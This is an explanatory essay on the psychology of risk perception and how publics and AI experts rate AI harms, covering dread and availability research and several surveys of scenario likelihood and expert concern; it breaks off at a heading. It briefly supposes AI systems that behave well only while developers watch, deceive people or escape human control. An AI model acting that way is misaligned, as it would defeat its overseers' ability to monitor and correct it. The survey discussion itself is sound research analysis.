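# Why publics and experts rank some AI harms as realistic and others as fiction

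## How people judge whether a risk is real

Risk perception is the field of psychology that studies which hazards people fear, which they ignore, and how closely their judgements match the record of deaths and damage. Psychologists developed its main methods in the 1970s, when disputes over nuclear power had made disagreement between the public and experts a political problem. Researchers now apply the same methods to artificial intelligence (AI). The harms that people attribute to AI range from lost jobs and faked election videos to autonomous weapons and human extinction. Some of these have already happened and others may never happen, and the public and AI experts often disagree about which ones to take seriously and which to dismiss as science fiction.

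The public and experts also disagree about radiation, which is an older and simpler case. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) summarised surveys from the United States and elsewhere in which the public rated nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, as much lower ones. Most radiation experts think nuclear power and waste are less dangerous than the public does, and X-rays and radon more dangerous. All four expose people to ionising radiation, so the physical agent cannot explain the pattern. Slovic, a psychologist who helped found the field, names trust in the people who manage a hazard as one of several explanations.

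### Four meanings of "realistic"

Part of the difficulty is that people use "realistic" to cover four separate judgements. A harm is imaginable if a person can picture who gets hurt, by what, and in what order. It is likely if they expect it to happen, worrying if it troubles them, and a priority if they want government to put it first.

One person can give four different answers about the same hazard. A swimmer may picture a shark attack in detail, put the chance of one near zero, feel afraid in the water anyway, and see no reason to spend public money on sharks. Someone else may think a pandemic is likely within thirty years, not worry about it, and care more about hospital waiting times. A survey that measures only one of these judgements is a poor guide to the other three. Two surveys can therefore rank the same harms differently even if opinions have not changed, because one measured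 what people expect and the other measured what worries them.

### Dread and unknown risk

The best-known attempt to find out what people mean by "risky" is the psychometric paradigm, a survey method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. In *Rating the Risks*, from the late 1970s, Slovic and colleagues applied it to 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, vaccinations, swimming and power mowers. The participants were a group of risk experts and three groups of laypeople: college students, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and members of the Active Club (a service organisation).

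The participants first put the 30 items in order. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the bottom item. They then rated every item on nine qualities:

- whether people face the risk voluntarily;
- whether death comes at once or later;
- whether the people exposed understand the risk;
- whether science understands it;
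- whether the person exposed can control it;
- whether it is new;
- whether it kills people singly or in large numbers;
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it;
- how likely it is that a mishap will be fatal.

Many of these ratings were correlated. Risks that people face voluntarily, for example, also tended to be rated as well known and controllable. This suggested that fewer than nine scales could describe the data, so the researchers used factor analysis to reduce them. This method finds the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures as much of the variation between hazards as possible, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remainder as possible. A last step rotates the two axes until each scale lies close to one of them, which makes the axes easier to interpret. Two dimensions were enough, and they looked the same in every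 group.

Their usual names, dread and unknown risk, come from Slovic's later article *Perception of risk* (1987). A hazard rates high on dread when people feel it is uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. It rates high on unknown risk, the opposite of familiarity, when it seems new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood. A hazard can be high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, most people dread a plane crash but find the danger familiar, while a new food additive may be unfamiliar without frightening anybody. Researchers have since asked people to rate AI harms on similar scales.

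Nuclear power is the standard example. In Slovic's 1987 table of 30 items, the students and the League members ranked it first for risk, the Active Club eighth, and the experts twentieth. The researchers also collected technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' risk scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" as another word for yearly deaths, while the laypeople's scores followed them only moderately. Combining the students' and League members' ratings of dread and lethality with their own guesses about deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one predicted their risk scores almost perfectly.

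Respondents rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less catastrophic. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the main technical assessment of the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any given year. The public and the experts therefore disagreed about how bad an accident could get. They also disagreed about what risk means, since it is defensible to define risk by the worst case as well as the average year.

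On average, the experts rated the nine qualities much as everyone else did. They too described nuclear power as dreaded and potentially catastrophic. But their risk scores were not related to any of the nine qualities. This suggests that the experts recognised the dread but did not factor it into their risk scores, which may help explain why their judgments differed from the public's.

Agreement between experts' risk scores and estimated deaths is weaker evidence that the experts are right than textbook accounts suggest. Death counts for car accidents and handguns are based on known victims, but the estimates for nuclear power relied on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood, as the researchers acknowledged. An expert whose score matches such an estimate may simply have made the same assumptions.

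*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The groups differed in much besides expertise, and none of the studies had matched them on age, education, gender or social position, which all correlate with risk judgements. According to *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), only one earlier study had measured accuracy, and its expert group consisted of 15 people from assorted fields. When Wright and colleagues compared insurance underwriters with university students, both groups ranked lethal events quite well, and the underwriters did only modestly better.

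A fairer test came out more favourably for expertise. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, compared 36 experienced Turkish helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men, and all had attended the same military academy and aviation school. Each rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as hydraulic failure or a bird strike. The experienced pilots' ratings corresponded better to how often the incidents really occurred, and the trainees gave significantly higher ratings to five of the 13, four of which were among the rarest. (The experienced pilots also leaned towards the riskier option in hypothetical scenarios, which may be a sign of overconfidence.)

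These pilots had feedback that many experts lack. After every accident, a committee investigates, assigns percentages to the causes, and sends a report to all units, which the pilots discuss. Thomson and colleagues link their result to Fergus Bolger and George Wright's earlier argument that expert judgement is likely to be good where the question resembles the expert's daily work and accurate feedback is available. For AI harms, this varies. A specialist in online fraud sees cases and learns how they turned out, but a machine-learning researcher who estimates the chance of human extinction has no past cases to learn from, and the question has little in common with building models. Such an estimate can still have value, but AI expertise is weaker evidence of accuracy for some harms than for others.

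Of the two dimensions, dread has stronger support than unknown risk. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings on the same nine scales for 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. Two components again accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in the ratings, but nearly all of that came from the first. The second explained only marginally more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component looked like dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second did not look much like unknown risk, because newness and being unknown to the people exposed were tied at least as strongly to the first. Hussain, Mata and Wulff suggest that the split into two may be an oversimplification. Explanations of AI fears that rely on the idea that "people fear the unknown" therefore need more support than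 the classic studies can provide.

Another objection is that the method explains differences between hazards better than differences between people. In the work of Hussain and colleagues, the nine scales together accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in perceived risk, a remarkable figure for psychology, but this was variation in average ratings. Averaging over many respondents removes most of the differences between them and leaves the differences between hazards. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued for years that the model explains well why nuclear power outranks bicycles, but much less well why one neighbour fears nuclear power and another does not. The gap between the public and experts is a difference between people, so a harm being high in dread cannot explain it alone. One would also have to show that the two groups feel different amounts of dread or, as in *Rating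 the Risks*, that they give it different weight.

### What comes easily to mind

Dread mainly affects how worrying a harm seems. A second line of research studies how people judge whether a harm is likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often use the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, someone guessing the local divorce rate may think of divorces among their friends. This is usually sensible because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it can mislead people when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

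The classic evidence concerns causes of death. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, formed 106 pairs from 41 causes for which the United States keeps yearly statistics. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more. People generally got the order right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, though there were some severe exceptions.

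| Less common cause | More common cause | True ratio | Students correct | League members correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Heart disease | 18.9 | 97% | 97% |
| Homicide | Suicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| All accidents | Stroke | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| Tornado | Asthma | 20.9 | 42% | 68% |
| Botulism | Lightning | 52 | 37% | 45% |

On average the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. In fact strokes killed 85 percent more.

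In a further experiment, people directly estimated how many deaths each cause produced a year. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. One group, told that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, put deaths from botulism at 379, when the true figure was about two, and deaths from heart disease at 25,900, when the true figure was 738,000. People also gave higher estimates for floods, tornadoes and cancer than for other causes of similar frequency, and lower estimates for diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis.

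Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage skewed people's estimates of how common different causes of death are, so they counted the deaths reported in the local daily paper in Eugene, Oregon, over 184 days. Homicide was 23 percent less common than suicide, yet the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times the space. Nineteen of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, never appeared. The researchers also told 30 students that vividness, memory and publicity distort such estimates and asked them to resist the distortion, but the students did no better than a group that had received no warning.

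*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) showed that this study is weaker evidence than psychologists assumed when they cited it, for decades, as proof that sensational news distorts people's fears. The original analysis did not include a statistical test of whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes of death differently. Pachur ran that test on the original American data and on the two replications that had measured both people's judgements and media coverage, one from Germany with 45 participants and one from Switzerland with 85. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American participants overestimated them. The combined data provided moderate evidence that drama made no difference to people's judgements. In every dataset, the number of cases people could recall among their own relatives, friends and acquaintances predicted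 their estimates.

The samples are small, and Pachur compared rank orders, which can miss errors of magnitude. Pachur also limits the conclusion to estimates of frequency, and leaves open whether coverage makes people more worried or changes what they want government to do. Still, the result counts against the simplest account of AI fears, in which people see a harm in the news and conclude that it is common. People seem able to discount examples from an unreliable source. How this applies to AI probably depends on the harm. Someone may well know a translator who has lost work to AI, or have a relative who fell for a cloned voice. But nobody knows a victim of an AI takeover, so people have only news, argument and fiction to judge that risk by. Studies of familiar causes of death cannot show how people treat such material when they have nothing better.

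### Picturing what has not happened

Experiments on imagination come closer to the case of unprecedented harms because they deal with events that have not yet happened. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Asking people to explain the victory as well as imagine it did not increase the effect, which suggests that the effect came from picturing the event rather than from thinking of reasons for it.

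A second experiment had less consistent results. Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' forecasts of the team's win-loss record did not differ.

*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985, reprinted 2002) reviews studies that found similar effects. In these studies, people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to think it more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe, so the effect extended to behavior as well as questionnaire answers.

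Sherman and colleagues then tested what happens when something is hard to imagine. They described an invented disease to students, giving some of them concrete, familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others symptoms that were difficult to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined catching the first version rated themselves as more likely to get it, while those who struggled to imagine the second rated themselves as less likely. People apparently take the difficulty of imagining something as a sign that it will not happen.

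The second half of this finding, that people judge an outcome less likely when they struggle to imagine it, may matter more for AI than the first. People already have pictures of some AI harms, many of them from films, though whether films raise fear is a separate question. Other harms are abstract, such as a gradual transfer of decisions to systems that nobody can check, or a model that behaves well only while its developers are watching. If difficulty lowers perceived likelihood, people will tend to underrate these abstract harms whatever their true probability. Specialists who have spent years working through the details should find them easier to picture, and may think them more likely for that reason alone, so ease of imagining could mislead either group. However, the experiments are small and mostly used students who had just finished a deliberate exercise in imagination. They show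 that the effect exists but do not measure how large it is for beliefs that people have held for years and heard others dispute.

### Feelings, signals and amplification

The affect heuristic connects judgments of likelihood with worry. People who use it judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one overall good or bad feeling about it. They therefore tend to see what they like as both useful and safe, even though risk and benefit often rise together in reality, since people tolerate dangerous technologies mainly when they are useful. Around 2000, the psychologist Melissa Finucane, working with Slovic and others, gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that its benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risk.

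Hussain and colleagues found that predictions based on written text and on the words people associate with a hazard captured some of its emotional tone that the nine standard scales had missed. Adding word associations to the scales raised the explained variation in perceived risk from about 82 to 91 percent. A person's estimate of one AI harm may therefore partly reflect a general liking or dislike of the technology. If the same people tell a survey that they worry about job loss, deepfakes and extinction, those worries may not be three independent judgements.

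A single event can also greatly change people's beliefs about future danger, even if it does little harm itself. Slovic calls the size of this change the event's signal value. The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter regulation and lasting public opposition because people took it as a sign that the operators did not understand their own technology. A train crash that kills many people may change very little, since everyone already knows how trains crash. Signal value tends to be high for hazards that people dread and understand poorly. A strong reaction to a minor accident can be rational. If the accident was much more likely to happen with an unsafe technology than with a safe one, it is good evidence of danger even if nobody died.

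Whether an event works as a signal depends on who passes it on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why risks that technical experts consider minor often produce strong public concern and heavy economic costs. They argued that most people learn about a hazard through journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, each of whom may make the risk seem larger or smaller. Social amplification of risk therefore includes playing a risk down as well as playing it up, and radon is plausibly a risk that has been played down. Their conceptual framework is much better at describing a public reaction afterwards than at predicting which hazard will cause one. A more specific mechanism that fits within the framework is the availability cascade, in which talk about a risk makes the risk seem more likely and so produces more talk.

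## Seventy-one AI scenarios rated by the public and by experts

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed application of the psychometric paradigm to AI. It compared 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 in the abstract) with 119 academic AI experts. The final version appeared in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Participants judged short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. Some were mundane, such as AI driving cars or teaching students. Others resembled film plots, in which AI becomes conscious, sees humans as a threat or destroys humanity. According to Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, the answers date from early 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a surge of news coverage.

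Each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios. They used six-point scales to rate how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. Another question, about risk to society, drew nearly the same answers as the one about personal risk, so the researchers dropped it. They converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. A likelihood of +25 on this scale means that the answers leaned somewhat towards "will happen", not that the scenario had a 25 percent probability.

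On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did (+25 versus +13), less risky (+19 versus +35) and more beneficial (+15 versus −5). The experts' rating of overall value was close to neutral (−4), while the public's was negative (−20). These levels depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the levels.

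### Where the two groups disagree

Experts rated 50 of the 71 scenarios as more likely than the public did, but the public gave higher likelihoods to the other 21, including most of the scenarios that resemble films.

| Scenario | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is humorous | +44 | −18 | −60 | −23 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |
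| AI prefers certain groups of people | +67 | +13 | +62 | +38 |
| AI improves our health | +69 | +20 | −19 | +5 |
| AI leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 | +18 | +40 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| AI has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | +27 | +51 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 | +23 | +39 |
| Criminals misuse AI | +91 | +68 | +78 | +68 |
| AI drives cars independently | +60 | +69 | −11 | +36 |
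| AI divides society | +44 | +42 | +58 | +47 |

The public and the experts differed most on how likely AI is to be humorous (62 points), followed by how likely it is to destroy humanity (56 points). They differed least, by little more than a point, on whether AI will divide society. Both groups thought AI rather unlikely to threaten their own private future, and their ratings were nearly the same.

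Part of the reversal may come from how the public used the scale. The experts' average likelihood ratings ran from −76 to +91, and the public's only from −46 to +69. People who are unsure or answer in a hurry tend to stay near the middle, which alone would make the public seem to take far-fetched scenarios more seriously than experts do. This could explain the results on extinction and machine consciousness, which both groups rated unlikely, but not those on loss of control or loneliness, where the public leaned towards "will happen" and the experts towards "will not".

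The public's ratings also varied much less between scenarios than the experts' did. The public rated loss of control about as likely as AI favouring certain groups of people, whereas the experts put the two 91 points apart. The public also thought AI at least as likely to destroy humanity as to create many jobs. This fits the earlier experiments on imagination, in which people judged an outcome less likely if they struggled to picture it. A machine escaping its makers is easy to picture, but an algorithm's bias is visible mainly in statistics, and someone refused a loan because of it may never find out why. However, Brauner and colleagues did not ask how easily people could picture each scenario. Some participants may also have taken "prefers certain groups" to mean that the machine has likes and dislikes, a stranger claim than most experts would have had in mind.

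Many of the public's answers seem to have been quick impressions. The median participant took just under ten minutes to complete 15 scenarios and several other questionnaires. The public gave the destruction of humanity an overall value of −43, less negative than the −51 it gave AI supervising people's private lives. Few people would defend that order if they had time to think. The experts gave the destruction of humanity −81. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative about existential threats, but their table shows that the experts were more negative about all three of the examples they give. They acknowledge that such brief scenarios capture emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

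### Expecting something without fearing it

Across the 71 scenarios, ratings of likelihood and risk were almost unrelated. The correlation was 0.04 among the experts and 0.15 among the public, and neither differed reliably from zero. This is partly unsurprising, since the list includes benefits as well as harms, and a benefit doesn't become frightening because it is likely. But even in scenarios that the two groups considered similarly likely, their risk ratings could differ. Both thought that AI will probably drive cars on its own, and the public was slightly more confident of it. The experts saw little personal risk in it, at −11, while the public put the risk at +36. The public's worry about self-driving cars therefore probably doesn't come from misjudging whether they are coming.

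Experts saw less risk than the public on average, but they gave the higher risk rating in 17 of the 71 scenarios. These include AI favouring certain groups, writing news independently, supervising behaviour in public, and falling into the hands of criminals. The experts also thought all four very likely. Several of the harms that worried them more than the public were of a kind that had already begun.

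The risk ratings are especially hard to interpret for extinction. The question asked how risky the development would be "for yourself personally", and the experts answered +31, well below their +78 for criminal misuse. If they had rated only how bad the outcome would be, extinction should have ranked at or near the top, so they probably discounted it because they thought it would not happen. Others may have rated severity alone, and a single question about "risk" cannot show who also considered likelihood.

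### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also asked whether the groups combine risk and benefit differently when they reach an overall verdict. For each participant they averaged the ratings of risk, benefit and value over the scenarios that person had seen. They then used linear regression, which finds the weights on risk and benefit that best predict value, and did so separately for each group. On the scale from −100 to +100, the results were:

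- experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The first number in each line is the predicted verdict of someone who rates both risk and benefit at the midpoint. A point of risk counted about half as much as a point of benefit for the public (the ratio of the two weights is 0.51) and about a third as much for the experts (0.31).

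An expert and a member of the public can agree on AI's risk and benefit and still have opposite predicted verdicts. Suppose both rate the risk at +100, the maximum, and the benefit at +50. For the expert, the baseline is −10.1, the risk subtracts 19.5 points and the benefit adds 31.2, so the predicted verdict is +1.6, which is just favourable. For the member of the public, the baseline is −3.6, the risk subtracts 36.1 and the benefit adds 35.2, so the predicted verdict is −4.5, which is unfavourable.

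However, the two equations produce the split in this example only when perceived risk is above about +55, far higher than either group's average. With risk at the midpoint and a benefit of +10, the split reverses, with the expert at about −4 and the member of the public at about +3, because the experts start from a lower baseline.

For the same reason, the weights do not explain why the public is more negative on average. The public would have been about as negative if it had weighed risk and benefit as the experts did. Its average ratings (+35 for risk and −5 for benefit) give a verdict of −20.1 in the experts' equation, and its actual verdict was −19.7. The gap between the two groups' verdicts comes mostly from their ratings of benefit, which account for about 13 points of it on the experts' weights, while their ratings of risk account for about 3. The groups seem to disagree more about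 what AI is good for than about how dangerous it is. For example, both rated AI destroying many jobs in the high forties for risk, but the experts saw some benefit in it and the public did not. The experts' verdict was +3 and the public's was −34.

Another reason to be careful with the claim that experts discount risk is that the two groups gave it nearly equal weight when Brauner and colleagues repeated the regression with scenarios in place of people. The weights were −0.483 for the experts and −0.504 for the public, so both groups rated scenarios that seemed riskier less favourably, and by about the same amount. The groups differ only when people are compared, because experts who saw more risk in AI overall were not much more negative about it than other experts. That difference is probably real, since it is about two and a half times its standard error, but it doesn't show that experts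 are more tolerant of danger in general.

The public's answers seem to reflect a single feeling more than the experts' do. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. Risk and benefit together explained 82 percent of the variation in the public's verdicts and 55 percent in the experts'. The public may rely more on the affect heuristic, but a habit of ticking the same side of every scale would produce the same pattern, and the survey cannot rule that out.

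### AI on the dread and unknown dimensions

Brauner and colleagues did not ask about dread or novelty, so their ratings cannot place AI on the two classic dimensions. Dread may still play a part in how the scenarios fall into groups. In an exploratory analysis that Petrova describes, the researchers found one cluster of supportive systems, such as health monitors and city planners, which the public and experts both generally approved of. Another cluster contained autonomous systems with power over people, such as those that make political decisions or determine warfare. The public was quicker than the experts to treat these as a single category of severe threat. Lack of control is part of what defines dread, which may explain why people group these scenarios together.

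Hussain and colleagues did measure AI directly in their Basel Risk Norms, but these ratings are less useful here than the size of the collection suggests. Participants rated one or two words without context, so the entry for AI averages over everything the term brought to mind, from spam filters to robot armies. The researchers finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's public launch, so the ratings reflect what English speakers thought of AI when few of them had talked to it. The second dimension in these data also did not correspond well to unknown risk, so AI's position on it would not show how unfamiliar people found the technology.

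*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on unfamiliarity. It applied the psychometric paradigm to digital hazards in a survey of 300 Italian workers, and sorted them into four profiles by how much dread and unknown risk they perceived. The profiles differed in self-reported expertise and in optimism bias, the belief that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. In all four, AI was the least familiar and most uncertain hazard, so someone can be relaxed about digital threats in general and still find AI the hardest of them to understand.

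This is consistent with the weakness of the unknown dimension in the Basel data. Unfamiliarity may add little once dread is accounted for across a thousand hazards as different as vaccination and nuclear energy, but it may be what sets AI apart within a short list of digital threats. Carbone and colleagues measured how the workers saw the hazards but did not vary how much they knew, so it doesn't follow that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar.

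### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent survey, asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees of the AI company Anthropic mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups gave similar accounts of AI's present abilities but expected very different things of the next few years. This casts doubt on the explanation that the gap in expectations exists because the public does not know what AI can already do. Ninety-one percent of the staff and 39 percent of the adults expected AI to be capable of a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

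Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups differ in how capable they expect AI to become, and perhaps in what they have seen it do for them, rather than in their theories of the labour market. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said that it cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59 percent of the staff. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, which gave median US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4 percent for the adults and 17.1 percent for the staff. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference.

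This resembles the German result, in which the groups' verdicts differed because their ratings differed, not because they weighed those ratings differently. If that holds more widely, teaching people how to weigh risks and benefits would do little to bring the two sides together. They would need to agree on what AI will be able to do and whom it will help. The comparison is limited because Anthropic's employees chose to work at a company that builds AI, and many have a financial stake in its success, so their expectations are not those of neutral experts. The questions also dealt with capabilities and the economy, so the answers provide little evidence about whether people find deepfakes or loss of control realistic.

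### How far the pattern holds elsewhere

Almost all research comparing experts with the public covers Europe and North America. The Pew Research Center has also found American experts more optimistic than American adults. Research in other regions mostly covers only the public, so it can show whether people are hopeful or worried but not whether local experts disagree with them.

Attitudes vary from country to country. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) used the same 71 scenarios in a small comparison of Germany and China, and found the German participants more cautious and the Chinese participants more optimistic about AI's benefits. A survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, cited by Brauner and colleagues, found mainly worry and futuristic expectations in the richer countries and more enthusiasm in the developing ones. *AI Alarm Bells* (Wyld, 2025) used the Munich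 Security Index, an international survey of perceived threats, and found that perceived risk from AI rose steadily in the G7 countries between 2022 and 2025. The German ratings from early 2023 may therefore be out of date even for Germany.

National averages can also make it seem that optimists live in some countries and pessimists in others. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with users of its Claude chatbot in 159 countries, reported that hope and alarm tended to coexist in the same person. Among the German public, by contrast, seeing more risk went with seeing less benefit. But Anthropic's interviewees already used a chatbot and agreed to be interviewed by one, so they represent their compatriots poorly.

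The expert sample in the German study also has weaknesses. The team invited about 450 AI researchers, starting with their own academic contacts, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, 77 were in Germany and 10 in the Netherlands. Half had worked on AI for five years or less, and 62 described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, so only a minority claimed to be experts. They were also younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 against 51, and 93 of the 119 were men. The main comparisons do not adjust for age or gender, a weakness they share with the older studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed. Some of the apparent effect of expertise may therefore be due to age, gender or working at a university.

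Each expert rated only 15 scenarios, so each scenario received about 25 expert ratings. If these varied as much as the experts' ratings did overall, the margin of error for a single scenario would be about plus or minus 26 points. The gaps of 40 to 60 points on extinction, loss of control and bias are too large to be due to chance in who answered, but small gaps could be, and so could apparent agreement. The sample is also too small to show whether specialists in different branches of AI disagree with one another, which requires the much larger surveys of experts alone. Some scenarios, such as loneliness and criminal misuse, depend on how people behave, which few AI researchers study.

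## Why surveys of experts produce different rankings

Surveys of far more AI experts than the 119 in the German study seem to contradict one another. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL), analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers. Only about 3 percent named existential risk (human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future) as their greatest worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how much harm 272 experts thought each of 24 AI risks might do. On average, they gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years.

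The two studies differ in almost everything that can affect a ranking, so it would be wrong to quote the first figure as proof that experts dismiss the worst AI harms, or the second as proof that they expect them.

| | UCL survey | Panel of 272 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Authors of AI papers | People with experience in AI risk |
| When | June–July 2024 | September–November 2025 |
| What they gave | One greatest worry, in their own words | A probability for each level of harm, for each risk |
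| Time horizon | None | Five years |
| Top of the ranking | Malicious use, misuse, misinformation | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks |

### One greatest worry against a probability

The UCL team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote replies. The researchers sorted these by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per reply. Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4 percent.

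A question like this records only each person's first choice. Suppose every respondent thought AI had a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity but worried more about fraud, which is already happening. Existential risk would then score zero. The 3.4 percent therefore doesn't measure how many researchers think an AI catastrophe is possible, or even how many worry about one.

The order also depends on how finely the team divided the replies, so it is safer to conclude that no single fear dominates. "Alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" each had a separate category. Together with existential risk, they make up 10.4 percent of replies (less if some replies fall under two of them), about the same as malicious use. But malicious use also grows when combined with related categories. Together with misuse, overuse and uncritical use, it accounts for nearly a quarter of replies.

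Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards. The 21.5 percent is the average number of points they gave the catastrophic level. They rated each risk separately, so an expert could give all 24 a high chance of catastrophe. The panel gave 18 of them at least 10 percent. The ranking is also less firm than it looks, because average severity on the five-point scale was 3.49 for each of the top three risks and 3.44 for the fifth, false information.

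Saeri and colleagues also asked a question closer to the UCL one, in which each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first: 26.8 percent of experts picked them, about twice the 12.5 percent expected if experts picked at random. Another risk, dangerous capabilities, got 21.6 percent. Overreliance, which means trusting AI systems too much and becoming dependent on them, ranked eighth on this question but only twentieth by severity.

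The researchers suggest that some risks may be more salient to people who do not specialise in them, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale left out. If salience is the reason, experts use the availability heuristic too, which would not be surprising, since most of them have presumably watched somebody accept a wrong answer from a chatbot. Part of the twelve-place gap may also come from who answered each question. All the experts chose top concerns, but only those who claimed knowledge of a risk rated its severity, and 111 of the 272 claimed knowledge of overreliance.

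### What counts as a catastrophe

In the Delphi study, a harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars, or did comparable intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. The team first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars, but raised it after pilot tests because some risks already do more damage than that every year. A wave of AI-assisted hacking could meet the higher threshold without killing anybody.

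"Dangerous capabilities" is also a broad category, covering systems that can deceive people, design weapons or break into computers, whether the harm comes from criminals, a system with the wrong goals or a malfunction. The 21.5 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI escapes human control or ends humanity.

Experts' estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how severe a harm the question describes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other specialists, who answered questions about two levels of harm in the same weeks of May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The forecast chance of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than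 10 percent of humanity by the same year was 1 percent if AI progressed slowly and 5 percent if it progressed rapidly.

A loose threshold does not fully explain the Delphi figure. The institute's experts thought that if the smaller kind of event ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62 percent gives roughly 16 percent, although medians do not multiply exactly. That event could come from any AI risk and needed only 50 deaths. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure, over a slightly shorter period, to a single risk with a threshold of a million deaths and the same 100 billion dollars. The intangible harms may explain some of the difference, but the two panels also had different members.

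### Who answers

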